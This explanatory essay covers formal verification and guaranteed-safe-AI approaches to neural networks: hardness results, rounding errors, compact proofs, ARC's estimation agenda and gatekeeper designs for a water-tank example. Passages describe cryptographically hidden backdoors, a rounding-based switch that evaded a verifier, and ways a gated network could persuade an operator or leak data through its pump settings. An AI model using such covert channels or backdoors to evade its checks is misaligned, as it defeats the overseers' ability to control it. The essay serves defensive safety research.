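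The other theorem is that a sound and fast verifier cannot be complete. Agarwal reasons that a fast verifier can try only a limited number of inputs, and two systems can agree on all of them even though only one is aligned. A sound verifier must then reject both. Agarwal's example is a classifier that receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number exceeds a threshold. It counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so tests that miss this interval give the same results for both.

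But under Agarwal's own definition, the verifier receives the system itself, including its weights. A verifier that can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05. The theorem therefore describes the limits of testing and doesn't rule out a proof that reasons about the weights. Without the theorem, the trilemma still holds for ReLU networks, but only as a restatement of NP-completeness.

Agarwal's experiment has a similar problem. It used interval bounds to check whether a trained network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs kept its output at 0.5 or more throughout a square. The bounds certified boxes covering up to 49 per cent of the square but were inconclusive for boxes covering 64 per cent or more. Agarwal attributes the inconclusive results to the second theorem, but loose intervals are a simpler explanation. Each ReLU switches on or off along a line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529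 regions, so a complete method would have to solve at most 529 small linear problems.

Completeness is also more than a developer needs. It requires the verifier to recognise every aligned system, whereas a developer wants to certify one.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Worst-case hardness would matter more if hard networks turned up in practice, and Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues showed in 2022 how a dishonest trainer could use cryptography to make them on purpose. The trainer uses a digital signature scheme, in which anyone can check a signature but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. A hidden part of the network checks whether the least significant digits of the input, such as imperceptible differences in pixel brightness, form a valid signature. If they do, the network gives the answer the trainer wants. The key holder can trigger this by slightly altering any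 picture. Nobody else can find such a picture in any feasible time, although there is one close to every ordinary picture.

Someone who inspects the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures. But for certain simple networks with a random first layer, Goldwasser and her colleagues hid the backdoor from inspection too. The trainer draws the random weights from a subtly skewed distribution. Under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient procedure can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and the training data.

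Unlike Agarwal's second theorem, this argument applies to a verifier that can read everything. The backdoored network is not robust, so a sound verifier never certifies it. If an efficient sound verifier regularly certified the honest networks, we could use its verdicts to distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the assumption rules out. Such a verifier must therefore refuse to certify nearly all the honest networks, even if they are robust.

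The result for readable weights covers only simple architectures, and doesn't show that large models from ordinary training are equally opaque. It is mainly a warning to people who get networks from someone they don't trust. They can protect themselves by accepting only networks that come with a proof of robustness they can check, since no such proof exists for a network with this kind of backdoor.

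### The gap in size

Hatfield-Dodds argued on more practical grounds that even a very small model, with "only a few billion floating point parameters", is far larger than verification tools can usefully handle.

The published sizes support him. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion. The leading American companies no longer disclose the sizes of their models. Kimi K2 is about 7,000 times as large as VGGNet16, the largest network in the verification competition. It is about 13 million times as large as the competition's small image transformers, which are a closer comparison because language models are also transformers.

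The number of weights is only part of the difficulty. Computing one set of simple bounds takes work roughly proportional to the number of weights, which a company that can train a large model could probably manage. The looseness of the bounds grows much faster, because each layer's bounds are calculated from those of the layer before. If each layer doubled the bounds' excess width, for example, the excess would grow about 4,000-fold over GPT-2's 12 layers and about 8 × 10^28-fold over GPT-3's 96. Splitting into cases helps little, since a computer a trillion times faster could handle only about 40 more undecided units by brute force.

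This is strong evidence that present methods would not work on a frontier model, but it does not prove that every method would fail. A method that found better intermediate statements to prove might need far fewer cases.

### Rounding

Hatfield-Dodds also argued that proofs which treat floating-point numbers as real numbers are "completely irrelevant". A network with a single unit shows what can go wrong:

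N(x) = relu(x + 2^53) − 2^53, with x between 0 and 1.

In exact arithmetic, N(x) = x, so the output is at least 0.9 whenever x is at least 0.9. But in the common 64-bit format, neighbouring numbers just above 2^53 are 2 apart. The computer rounds x + 2^53 to 2^53 and the program returns 0 for every x, so the proof about the formula does not hold for the program.

Researchers have produced such failures in realistic networks. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard took image classifiers that a complete verifier had certified as robust around particular pictures, and found permitted changes to those pictures that made the running networks misclassify them. They searched near the point where the verifier's result changed, because tiny errors matter most there. In 2021 Dániel Zombori and colleagues built a network with a hidden switch that depended on rounding, and the same verifier failed to detect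 it.

Sound tools account for rounding error by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. In the example, x + 2^53 then lies between 2^53 and 2^53 + 2, and the output lies between 0 and 2, so the tool correctly no longer proves that the output is at least 0.9. If the order of addition may vary between machines, the limits have to cover every order, or the developer has to fix the order in the deployed program. Other tools analyse the network's source code, including its rounding, instead of its formula.

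A proof in exact arithmetic also remains useful if it leaves a margin for rounding errors. If the exact output stays at least 0.01 inside its limit, and rounding can shift it by at most 0.001, the program's output stays within the limit too. Adding k numbers in any order causes an error of at most about k × u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. For 10,000 numbers in a 32-bit format, this bound is 0.06 per cent of that sum. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that developers often use for language models, u is 65,536 times larger, so the bound is useless for that many numbers, though processors usually do the adding in 32 bits.

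Hatfield-Dodds's conclusion is therefore too strong for small networks, where a careful tool can account for rounding by using somewhat looser bounds. Loose bounds are already a problem in large models, and accounting for rounding makes that problem worse.

### A proof with nothing to prove

A computer with unlimited speed, memory and precision could run GPT-2 on every possible input and write the results in a table with about 10^4814 rows. Complexity, size and rounding would no longer matter. Anyone who wanted to prove the model harmless would still have to say which rows count as harmful, and no calculation with the weights could settle that, because whether a text does harm depends on people and circumstances outside the model.

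Even a perfect judge could not mark some of the rows as safe or harmful. Suppose half the people who ask a chatbot for the lethal dose of a medicine are nurses and half are poisoners. They all type the same words and get the same answer, which helps the nurses prevent accidents and the poisoners commit murder.

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, puts this in terms of information theory. Let O be the truth about whether an outcome is harmful, and H(O) its entropy, the uncertainty about it in bits. Let S be the specification, and I(O; S) the number of bits that S reveals about O. Young's claim is that, for an ambiguous or context-dependent concept such as harm,

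I(O; S) < H(O).

In the example, H(O) is 1 bit because the two cases are equally likely, and a specification based only on the text provides 0 bits of information about O. But uncertainty alone doesn't make the inequality strict, because if harm depended only on the text, a specification could in principle capture all of it. Young's conclusion assumes that harm depends partly on facts the specification doesn't include. That is plausible for advice about medicines but much less plausible for a limit on water temperature.

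Yao makes a more sweeping claim, that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible, based on what he calls the Enumeration Paradox. Developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for a task, but he argues that teaching a model to be safe takes examples that only someone with such a list could provide. Yao overlooks that it can be much easier to say what counts as acceptable than to say how to achieve it. For example, a proof that a chess program never makes an illegal move needs only the rules for legal moves, which fit on a page, even though nobody can write down the rules for playing brilliantly. His argument is stronger for a requirement like "be helpful", which is about as hard to define as the task itself.

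A developer could train a second network to recognise harmful answers, then try to prove that the first network never gives an answer the second would flag. That statement is precise, but proving it would not rule out harmful answers that the second network fails to recognise.

Some properties therefore can't be proved because nobody has specified them, but this doesn't prevent proofs of properties that have been specified, such as those of the aircraft networks. For a general chatbot, the properties that people can specify today, such as a limit on the length of its answers, leave out most of what people worry about.

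### Networks that are easier to verify

The hardness results concern arbitrary networks, but developers can choose to build networks that are easier to verify. Similarly, Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for all programs, but engineers can still write programs in forms that allow a proof. For networks, Sälzer and Lange show that verification is fast when the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however large the rest of the network is.

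Froese and colleagues identify another favourable case, networks whose output is a convex function of the input, so that its graph curves only upwards. For these networks, a computer can quickly find one version of the Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which the output can change as the input changes. If that rate is 3, for example, changing any input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3, so the constant gives a robustness guarantee for every input at once. But requiring convexity makes a network less flexible. The inputs that keep a convex output below a given threshold always form a single region without holes or dents, and few useful categories of pictures or sentences have that shape. Training for tight bounds also reduces accuracy, as the competition's image classifiers showed, and nobody has built a language model that is both easy to verify and competitive with the leading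 ones.

Omohundro accepts that bounding methods are unlikely to be practical for transformers. In his reply to Hatfield-Dodds, he said this doesn't matter because a gatekeeper can check each proposed action instead. He also gave a reason to want proofs, though it doesn't make them any easier to obtain. He argued that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, since powerful AI systems will find and exploit any weaknesses it has.

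A gatekeeper takes the large model's size and rounding out of the problem, but somebody still has to write down which outcomes are acceptable.

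## Can understanding a network's internals make proofs about it shorter?

The hardness results concern arbitrary networks, but a network trained to do a task well usually has some method for it, and someone who knows the method may be able to skip most of the cases a verifier would have to check. Suppose a network has 300 inputs between −1 and 1, gives each input x two units, relu(x) and relu(−x), and outputs the sum of all 600. A verifier that tried every combination of active and inactive units would face 2^300 cases. But relu(x) + relu(−x) is the absolute value of x, which is at most 1, so the output is at most 300. The best reason to keep working on the weights is that if large models also contain structure that people or programs can discover, proofs about them might be far shorter than the worst case suggests.

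### Compact proofs

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used such interpretations to shorten proofs. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each transformer has one attention layer and about 8,300 weights. On average, the transformers got 99.92 per cent of inputs right.

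The network has 64^4 possible inputs, about 17 million, so a computer can try them all. Doing so proves the exact accuracy but takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations, or 140 trillion. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least zero takes no computation. Gross and colleagues looked for proofs between these extremes. Each proof consists of a program that reads the weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. They measure a proof's length by the number of operations its program performs.

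In their interpretation, each network gives much more attention to larger numbers. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so 50 gets about 41 times as much as 47. The network then copies the number it attends to most. The order of the four numbers hardly matters.

The first large saving needs only part of this. If order is ignored, the network scores the right answer above a given wrong one when a certain sum, with one term for each input number, is positive. For the input 50, 20, 30, 40, that sum is the average of the sums for 50, 20, 20, 40 and 50, 30, 30, 40. If the network gets both of those inputs right, their sums are positive, so the average is positive too and the network also gets the original input right. The program therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, and it assumes the worst about their order. This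 takes about 2^25 operations, a four-millionth of the number needed to try every input. The program guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent across the 151 networks.

To shorten the proof further, the program cannot list even the combinations of three numbers. Instead, it examines parts of the network separately and adds up their worst cases. Like interval bounds, this is loose when the parts depend on the same input number, because their worst cases may need that number to have different values. The interpretation shows which parts depend mainly on which numbers, so Gross and colleagues could regroup the terms before taking the worst cases. This raised the guaranteed accuracy from 35 to 70 per cent. The resulting proof takes about 2^21 operations, a sixteenth as many as the previous one.

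Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and tested the approach on 604 more networks, which take lists of numbers of other lengths. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. Among proofs of similar length, bounds tended to be tighter for networks that matched the interpretation more closely.

These results guarantee average accuracy over all possible inputs, whereas a robustness proof covers only inputs near one example. But a bound of 95.3 per cent still allows the network to fail on nearly one input in twenty, which is far too weak for a property that must always hold.

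### Small errors that add up

Every interpretation leaves something out. In the transformers that find the largest number, one pattern in the table of attention scores is about 620 times as strong as the next, so ignoring everything else changes the scores very little. But the table is a product of several matrices, and when Gross and colleagues simplified each one separately, they had to allow for the leftover errors combining in the worst way. The bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed practically nothing.

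For example, suppose a calculation includes 10,000 leftover terms, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are unrelated, most of the terms cancel and the total is typically about 1. But a proof has to allow for a total as large as 100 unless we can show that the signs don't all agree. Checking every term would show this, but it would make the proof long again. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. They see this as a key obstacle to compact proofs, and it is likely to be worse in networks with many layers.

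Later work has extended the method without removing this obstacle. In 2024 Wilson Wu and three colleagues, including Gross, studied networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so each network has 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof ran three times faster than trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained. That saving is much smaller than the factor of four million in the earlier work.

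Researchers also use compact proofs to grade interpretations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes giving a verifier the weights and a proposed explanation, where a better explanation should yield a tighter bound with less computation. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) applies the idea to a small language model with about 33 million weights. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the activity of several layers of the first with one shared set of features. The aim is to bound the distance between the language model's final internal values and the crosscoder's reconstruction of them. A tight bound would show that the crosscoder's description is faithful, but it wouldn't be evidence that the language model is safe.

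In the early work, people found the interpretations largely by hand. That would be infeasible for a model with billions of weights, so some researchers are automating the search. For example, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about automated methods that find circuits (the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour) and give provable guarantees about them.

### Estimates in place of proofs

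The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, takes a different approach and assumes that errors don't line up when they have no apparent reason to. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes "heuristic arguments", which treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relation between them. Unlike a valid proof, such an argument is defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn it.

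Suppose a network gives a harmful output only when two of its units are both active, and each unit is active on 10 per cent of inputs. From these facts, one can prove only that the harmful output occurs on between 0 and 10 per cent of inputs. The presumption of independence gives an estimate of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. Suppose somebody then reads the weights and finds that both units depend on the same input x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that both are active when x exceeds 0.9. The units are then always active together, and the estimate rises to 10 per cent. If the second unit is instead active when x is below 0.1, they are never active together, and the estimate falls to zero. The estimate of 1 per cent was wrong in both cases, although the proved range was correct.

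Christiano and colleagues left open whether any general procedure can accept the good arguments of this kind without also accepting spurious ones.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants such estimates mainly for catastrophes too rare to appear in tests. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each of which holds on one input in a million. All three hold together with probability 10^-18, so random testing would take about 10^18 runs to measure this, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take only about 3 million. The calculation assumes that the conditions are independent. If someone has planted a trigger in the network that brings about all three, the true probability could be much higher.

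ARC also requires the estimates to be "mechanistic", a term it has not formally defined. Roughly, the estimate must follow from the network's structure and must not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a crude analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network returns 1 on each of 100 test inputs. Ordinary sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would use 1 for only those 100 inputs and keep an average of 0 for the rest until given an explanation of the results. This makes more sense for a model that might behave well only on the kinds of inputs testers try than for an ordinary program, where it seems perverse.

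ARC's central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that a mechanistic estimator can always be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation, if given a suitable explanation of the network. ARC expects a program to read this explanation, which may be about as large as the network and incomprehensible to people.

### Results for random networks

The best evidence so far comes from untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) gave simple layered networks random weights and estimated their average output over inputs drawn from the bell-shaped normal distribution. If a single unit receives such an input z, a formula gives the average of relu(z) as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging 10,000 random samples would typically miss this by about 0.006.

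In later layers, the distributions are no longer exactly normal, so the method, called cumulant propagation, tracks averages, correlations and a series of higher-order corrections, and approximates how each layer changes them. Bound propagation also works layer by layer, but it has to enclose every possible value, while cumulant propagation describes what usually happens.

For networks with two hidden layers of 256 units each, the best versions of the method matched the accuracy of sampling with about a thousandth of the computation. With four hidden layers, or about 330,000 weights, the advantage was 10-fold to 100-fold. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed number of layers, the advantage grows in proportion to the network's width if the required error is small enough. They proved this for units that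 compute polynomials and expect it to extend to ReLUs.

Cumulant propagation did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate how often an output unit's input exceeded a high threshold, with about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. If the event happens once in 570,000 inputs, that many samples will almost certainly contain no example of it. At this probability, the method had a typical error of less than 30 per cent, and it beat the alternatives down to about one in 50 million. Jacob Hilton of ARC reported in the talk *Low probability estimation* that methods using a model's internals had also beaten naive sampling in the group's earlier experiments.

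None of these estimates guarantees anything about a particular network. The theorem bounds the average error over random weights, so the estimate for any one network could still be far off. Training also makes the presumption of independence harder to justify, because it selects weights that work together.

Depth is a problem even for untrained networks. In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd ran a public contest to estimate the outputs of random networks, and the first round used networks with 32 layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling". One participant's summary, *A technique census of Phase 1*, reports that the advantage of one version of cumulant propagation fell from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32. For the second round, which closed in October, the organisers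 made the networks four times as wide and half as deep so that methods of this type would be more competitive. AIcrowd says the ultimate goal is to find methods for trained networks, which it calls "remarkably hard".

### The smallest trained networks

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, shows how hard trained networks are to understand. It is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

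One network has 10 weights and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC's researchers showed from the weights that the network's decision depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in different regions of the input space. The sign is always right except in two regions, where a₀ and a₁ differ by only about one part in 2,000, so the network errs only when the two numbers are almost equal. A handful of calculations gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Measuring it would take tens of thousands of random trials.

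The largest network that ARC says it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. The next one its researchers studied closely has 432 and picks out the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. They found that one unit approximately stores the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one, and that several others store similar maximums. They used this idea to design by hand a network that was 99 per cent accurate. But they could not explain most of the trained network's units, or account for the errors in their approximations, so they could not estimate its accuracy from the weights as well as sampling does. They would consider success on this network a major research breakthrough.

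Gross and colleagues could prove something about a transformer with 8,300 weights, while ARC cannot explain a network with 432, because the two groups set different standards. A compact proof can ignore whatever nobody understands, though this lowers the accuracy it can guarantee. ARC wants an estimate close to the true accuracy.

### Turning a network into code

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed avoiding proofs about networks by extracting the algorithm a network has learned and verifying that as ordinary code. Eric Michaud, Tegmark and eight colleagues tried the extraction step in *Opening the AI black box* (2024). They trained recurrent networks, which read an input step by step and carry a memory between steps, on 62 simple algorithmic tasks. Their program tried to rewrite the memory as whole numbers or bits, recorded in a table how each step changed them, and searched for a short formula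 that reproduced the table. It then wrote the result as Python code.

One task was to add two binary numbers. The extracted program works from right to left, reading one digit from each number (a and b) and remembering only the carry (c). It outputs 1 when a + b + c is odd, and carries a 1 when a + b + c is at least 2. There are only eight combinations of a, b and c to check. If every step outputs the correct digit and passes on the correct carry, the program adds numbers of any length correctly. Testing alone could not prove this, because there are infinitely many pairs of numbers to test.

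The method produced a working program for 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4, the OpenAI language model used for comparison, wrote programs that solved 30 tasks but failed on 13 of the 32 that the method solved. The networks were extremely small. Gross and colleagues describe them as two-dimensional, whereas their own transformer has 32 dimensions.

A proof about the extracted code applies to the network only if someone also proves that the two always give the same output. A developer can avoid this second proof by deploying the code and discarding the network, but then the code has to do everything the network did. That is easy for addition, but a language model has absorbed a vast number of facts and associations, and a program that reproduced them all might be as long and as hard to verify as the weights. A network's weights and the instructions for multiplying them are already a program, so extraction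 helps only if it finds a much simpler one. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) targets only the attention step in transformers. Programs that describe single components could help people understand a model but wouldn't replace it.

### Finding explanations for large models

Compact proofs refute one version of the intractability claim, that proving something about a trained network's behaviour on all inputs must take about as long as trying them all, but they don't refute Hatfield-Dodds's claim about the models people worry about. Nobody has produced a useful compact proof, mechanistic estimate or extracted program for the behaviour of a whole frontier model. The successes with trained networks involve tasks that a programmer could solve in a few lines of code, so the researchers knew roughly what they were looking for, whereas no one has a comparable description of what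 a language model does.

Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, largely agrees about the present. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he writes that he could measure how often GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, solves randomly generated mathematics problems, but could not predict this rate by analysing how the model works. He thinks it very likely that a good explanation exists. ARC's plan also requires that finding the explanation be not much harder than training the model, and he puts the chance of that at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

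The finished weights may also not be enough to understand a network. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals no more than running it. Someone could in principle scramble a network the same way, much as a dishonest trainer could hide a backdoor. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, explains that ARC therefore hopes to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. This would help a developer understand its own model, but wouldn't help someone who has only the weights. The researcher adds that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify such structure and use it to improve an estimate.

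A working estimator would still need a description of the inputs the model will receive and a mathematical function that scores the model's outputs or the resulting states of the world. He considers the choice of that function the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

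## How does a guarantee relative to a world model work?

Guaranteed safe AI leaves the network unexplained and applies the mathematics to its surroundings. A water tank with a pump is enough to show all the parts. Every minute, households draw water from the tank, and a neural network decides how much water the pump adds. Let x be the level at the start of a minute, u the amount pumped and d the amount drawn. The level a minute later is

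x′ = x + u − d.

The pump can add any amount from 0 to 2. Nobody knows the demand in advance, but it always lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The tank runs dry below 0 and overflows above 10.

The world model M is this equation together with the range for d. After the pump adds u, M allows every level from x + u − 1.5 to x + u − 0.5. The specification φ is 0 ≤ x′ ≤ 10. The verifier has to establish that every level M allows meets φ, and two comparisons are enough for that:

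1.5 − x ≤ u ≤ 10.5 − x.

The left-hand limit keeps the tank from running dry when demand is highest, and the right-hand limit keeps it from overflowing when demand is lowest. Suppose the level is 9.2 and the network proposes u = 1.6. The right-hand limit is 10.5 − 9.2 = 1.3, so the verifier rejects this value. If demand were only 0.5, the level would reach 10.3.

### The three parts and their levels

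Dalrymple and colleagues define guaranteed safe AI as a family of approaches that equip AI systems with "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" by combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Ammann explains how these parts fit together in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The specification is a property stated in the world model's terms, so nobody can specify "no overflow" unless the model includes a water level. The verifier checks the system and works out the limits, possibly probabilistic, within which the system will stay safe.

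Developers can build each part more or less rigorously, and Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options. World models run from level 0 to level 5:

- At level 0 there is no explicit model, only whatever assumptions the training data happen to contain.
- Level 1 is a simulator learned from data that nobody can read.
- Level 2 is a learned system that generates many readable cause-and-effect models. People can test it by checking that it gives enough weight to models that scientists have already written.
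- At level 3, human experts have audited the whole model.
- At level 4, someone has proved that the model is a sound simplification of the basic laws of physics.
- Level 5 uses no particular model and requires guarantees that hold in every possible world.

The tank model would be roughly at level 3 once a water engineer had approved it.

Specifications range from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which is a complete and correct encoding of everything people might want in any context. Nobody knows how to write a level 7 specification. In between, the lower levels rely on a learned judgement of what people want, and the higher ones rely on explicit formal statements that people can inspect.

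Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10. Level 0 gives no quantitative result, and the levels just above it are forms of testing. Higher levels use procedures that calculate a limit on the probability of failure and get closer to the right answer the longer they run. Verifiers at the top of the scale produce formal proofs that a separate program can check.

Not every combination of levels gives a guarantee. Without a world model or a specification, there is no statement to prove. Testing gives no guarantee unless the tester makes assumptions about future inputs. A procedure that calculates a probability can qualify if its rate of convergence is known, because the user can then work out how far off the answer may be. A high level in one part doesn't make up for a low level in another. For example, a flawless proof about a level 1 simulator establishes only what the simulator will do.

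Dickson doubts that the weaker guarantees are worth much. In a discussion of his essay, he pointed out that a DNA synthesis machine with a 1 per cent chance of making a dangerous pathogen is of little interest, and he asked for an example of a useful guarantee well short of certainty. His objection applies to large probabilities, and a proof that the chance is below one in a billion would still be valuable. But small probabilities add up when a system acts often. If the verifier proves only that the tank's risk of overflowing is at most one in a million each minute, the limit for a year (525,600 minutes) is about 53 per cent. To keep the yearly limit to one in a thousand, the verifier would have to prove that the risk each minute is at most about two in a billion.

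### Over-approximation and nondeterminism

Let R(s, a) be the set of outcomes that can really follow action a in situation s. The world model M is a sound over-approximation if, for every situation and action it covers,

R(s, a) ⊆ M(s, a).

This means the model allows everything that can really happen, so a guarantee proved for the model also holds in the world. Suppose the verifier has proved that every outcome in M(s, a) meets φ. Whatever really happens is in R(s, a), and therefore in M(s, a), so it meets φ.

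Bounds on a neural network must meet the same kind of condition to be sound. A verifier can prove that its bounds contain every real output because the network's arithmetic is written down. But nobody has a complete list of what can happen to a water tank, so the condition on M rests on evidence about the world.

An action that fails the check may still be safe. In the example above, pumping 1.6 at a level of 9.2 is harmless whenever demand is at least 0.8. The verifier rejects it because the model also allows lower demand.

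Over-approximation can account for uncertainty about the present as well as the future. Suppose the gauge on the tank may be wrong by up to 0.2 either way. When it reads 9.2, the true level may be 9.4, so the upper limit on u drops from 1.3 to 1.1. The true level may also be 9.0, so the lower limit rises by 0.2. This makes slightly less of the tank usable, but the guarantee holds without an exact gauge.

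The range for demand is an example of nondeterminism, since it comes without probabilities. A probabilistic model requires a stronger assumption, such as that demand is equally likely to take any value from 0.5 to 1.5. Pumping 1.6 at a level of 9.2 would then cause an overflow 30 per cent of the time, but that figure depends on the assumption being correct.

Ammann wants world models that combine both kinds of uncertainty. Such a model contains a set of probability distributions and doesn't say which one is right. To guarantee that the risk is at most ε, the verifier must prove it for all of them:

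for every distribution P in M(s, a): P(the outcome violates φ) ≤ ε.

Suppose demand is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 on wet days and between 1 and 1.5 on dry days, and nobody can forecast the weather. Pumping 1.6 at a level of 9.2 overflows the tank 60 per cent of the time on wet days and never on dry ones. The verifier has to use 60 per cent. An average of 30 per cent would be right only if wet and dry days were equally common, and the model contains no such assumption.

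A model like this can leave out a lot. Demand depends on when people take showers, on the weather and on what is on television, and the tank model replaces all of that with two numbers. In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, a defender of the plan made the general point that the world model has to predict only the variables that matter to the specification, and only for outputs the AI system might produce. Similarly, engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a certain strength without modelling the climate.

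The defender was answering a critic who had argued that caution doesn't help much when safe and dangerous actions look alike. The critic's example was code that may contain a "zero-day", a security hole that nobody has reported. If a model can't distinguish such code from harmless code, it has to allow for harm from both, so the verifier would never let any code run. The tank avoids this problem because even a crude range for demand leaves plenty of safe pump settings.

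### The gatekeeper's cycle

In the tank, the verifier can work out the permitted range by itself. In harder problems, finding a proof may take far more work than checking it, and the AI system can do the finding. A gatekeeper then goes through the following steps each time the system wants to act:

1. It reads the current situation s from its own sensors.
2. The AI system proposes an action a, together with a proof that every outcome in M(s, a) meets φ.
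3. A small checking program goes through the proof line by line, using the gatekeeper's own copies of s, M and φ.
4. If every line is valid and the last line is the required statement, the gatekeeper carries out the action. Otherwise it blocks the action and uses a fallback.
5. The world moves on, and the cycle starts again.

The gatekeeper needs its own copies because a valid proof of the wrong statement is useless. A network that could edit M might prove that pumping 1.6 is safe in a tank with a capacity of 12.

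For the tank, the proof for u = 1.2 at a level of 9.2 has two lines: 9.2 + 1.2 − 0.5 = 9.9, which is at most 10, and 9.2 + 1.2 − 1.5 = 8.9, which is at least 0. The checker only has to verify the arithmetic. For u = 1.6, no valid proof exists, so the network can't get the action approved, whatever its capabilities or goals.

A check on each action protects the tank for one minute at a time. To protect it indefinitely, the gatekeeper must never reach a safe level at which every action is forbidden. The permitted amounts are those that lie between 1.5 − x and 10.5 − x and that the pump can also deliver, which means between 0 and 2. When x is between 0 and 10:

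- 1.5 − x is at most 1.5, so the pump can always deliver enough to keep the tank from running dry.
- 10.5 − x is at least 0.5, so the pump can always be turned down far enough to prevent an overflow.
- 1.5 − x is always less than 10.5 − x, so the two requirements never conflict.

A permitted action therefore exists at every safe level, and the guarantee follows by induction. The tank starts at a safe level. Whenever the level is safe, the gatekeeper can carry out a permitted action, and every permitted action leads to another safe level. So the level stays between 0 and 10 as long as the model is right.

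The argument does not depend on any property of the network, so it would hold even if an attacker had retrained the network. This is the main attraction of the design, since the proof does not involve any of the things that make a large model hard to verify.

The argument assumes that the network can affect the tank only through u. If it could also send messages to the engineer on duty, it might persuade her to open a valve by hand, and M contains no such valve. The network could also use u itself to send information. At a level of 5, every pump setting is permitted, so if the pump can be set in hundredths, the network can choose freely among 201 values. That is enough to send 7.6 bits a minute, or about half a megabyte a year, to anyone who can watch the pump.

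To counter hidden messages, Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution meets the specification and that no other solution does. For the tank, the specification could require the smallest permitted amount. The network can then either give the one correct answer or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. Where no unique answer exists, she suggests limiting how much information the choice of answer can carry.

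### Backup controllers

When the gatekeeper blocks an action, it needs a permitted action to fall back on, because demand continues to drain the tank. If the level is 0.3 and the gatekeeper responds to a bad proposal by switching off the pump, a demand of 1.5 empties the tank. One simple fallback rule is to pump 1.5 when the level is below 5 and 0.5 otherwise, which keeps the tank within its limits from every safe level.

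Engineers call the general arrangement the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it as a primary controller that performs well but hasn't been fully verified, a backup controller that provides a safe response, and a monitor that switches to the backup when it detects an imminent violation. The paper's example is Auto GCAS, an aircraft system that prevents collisions with the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up.

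The monitor can't simply wait until the next state would be unsafe. Suppose the pump takes a minute to respond, so that the amount v that the network chose last minute arrives only now. At a level of 9.2 with v = 1.6, nothing has gone wrong yet, but the level may reach 10.3 whatever the network now chooses. The state is safe but not recoverable. To stay out of such states, the gatekeeper must keep x + v between 1.5 and 10.5, and it can do this by requiring

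3 − (x + v) ≤ u ≤ 11 − (x + v).

The pump can always deliver an amount in this range if x + v is within its limits, so the same induction works. The gatekeeper now checks two minutes ahead instead of one, which still protects the tank indefinitely.

Ammann is therefore not troubled by the objection that proofs may be feasible only over short periods. The proof only has to show that the backup can still rescue the system after the main controller's next action, not that the main controller will always behave well. She says this may take a check of only two time steps. But a short check is enough only if somebody has already shown that the backup can keep the system safe from then on. For the tank, the proof that a permitted action exists at every level showed this. Where no such proof is available, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting the AI system run for a fixed period and shutting it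 down unless it passes verification again.

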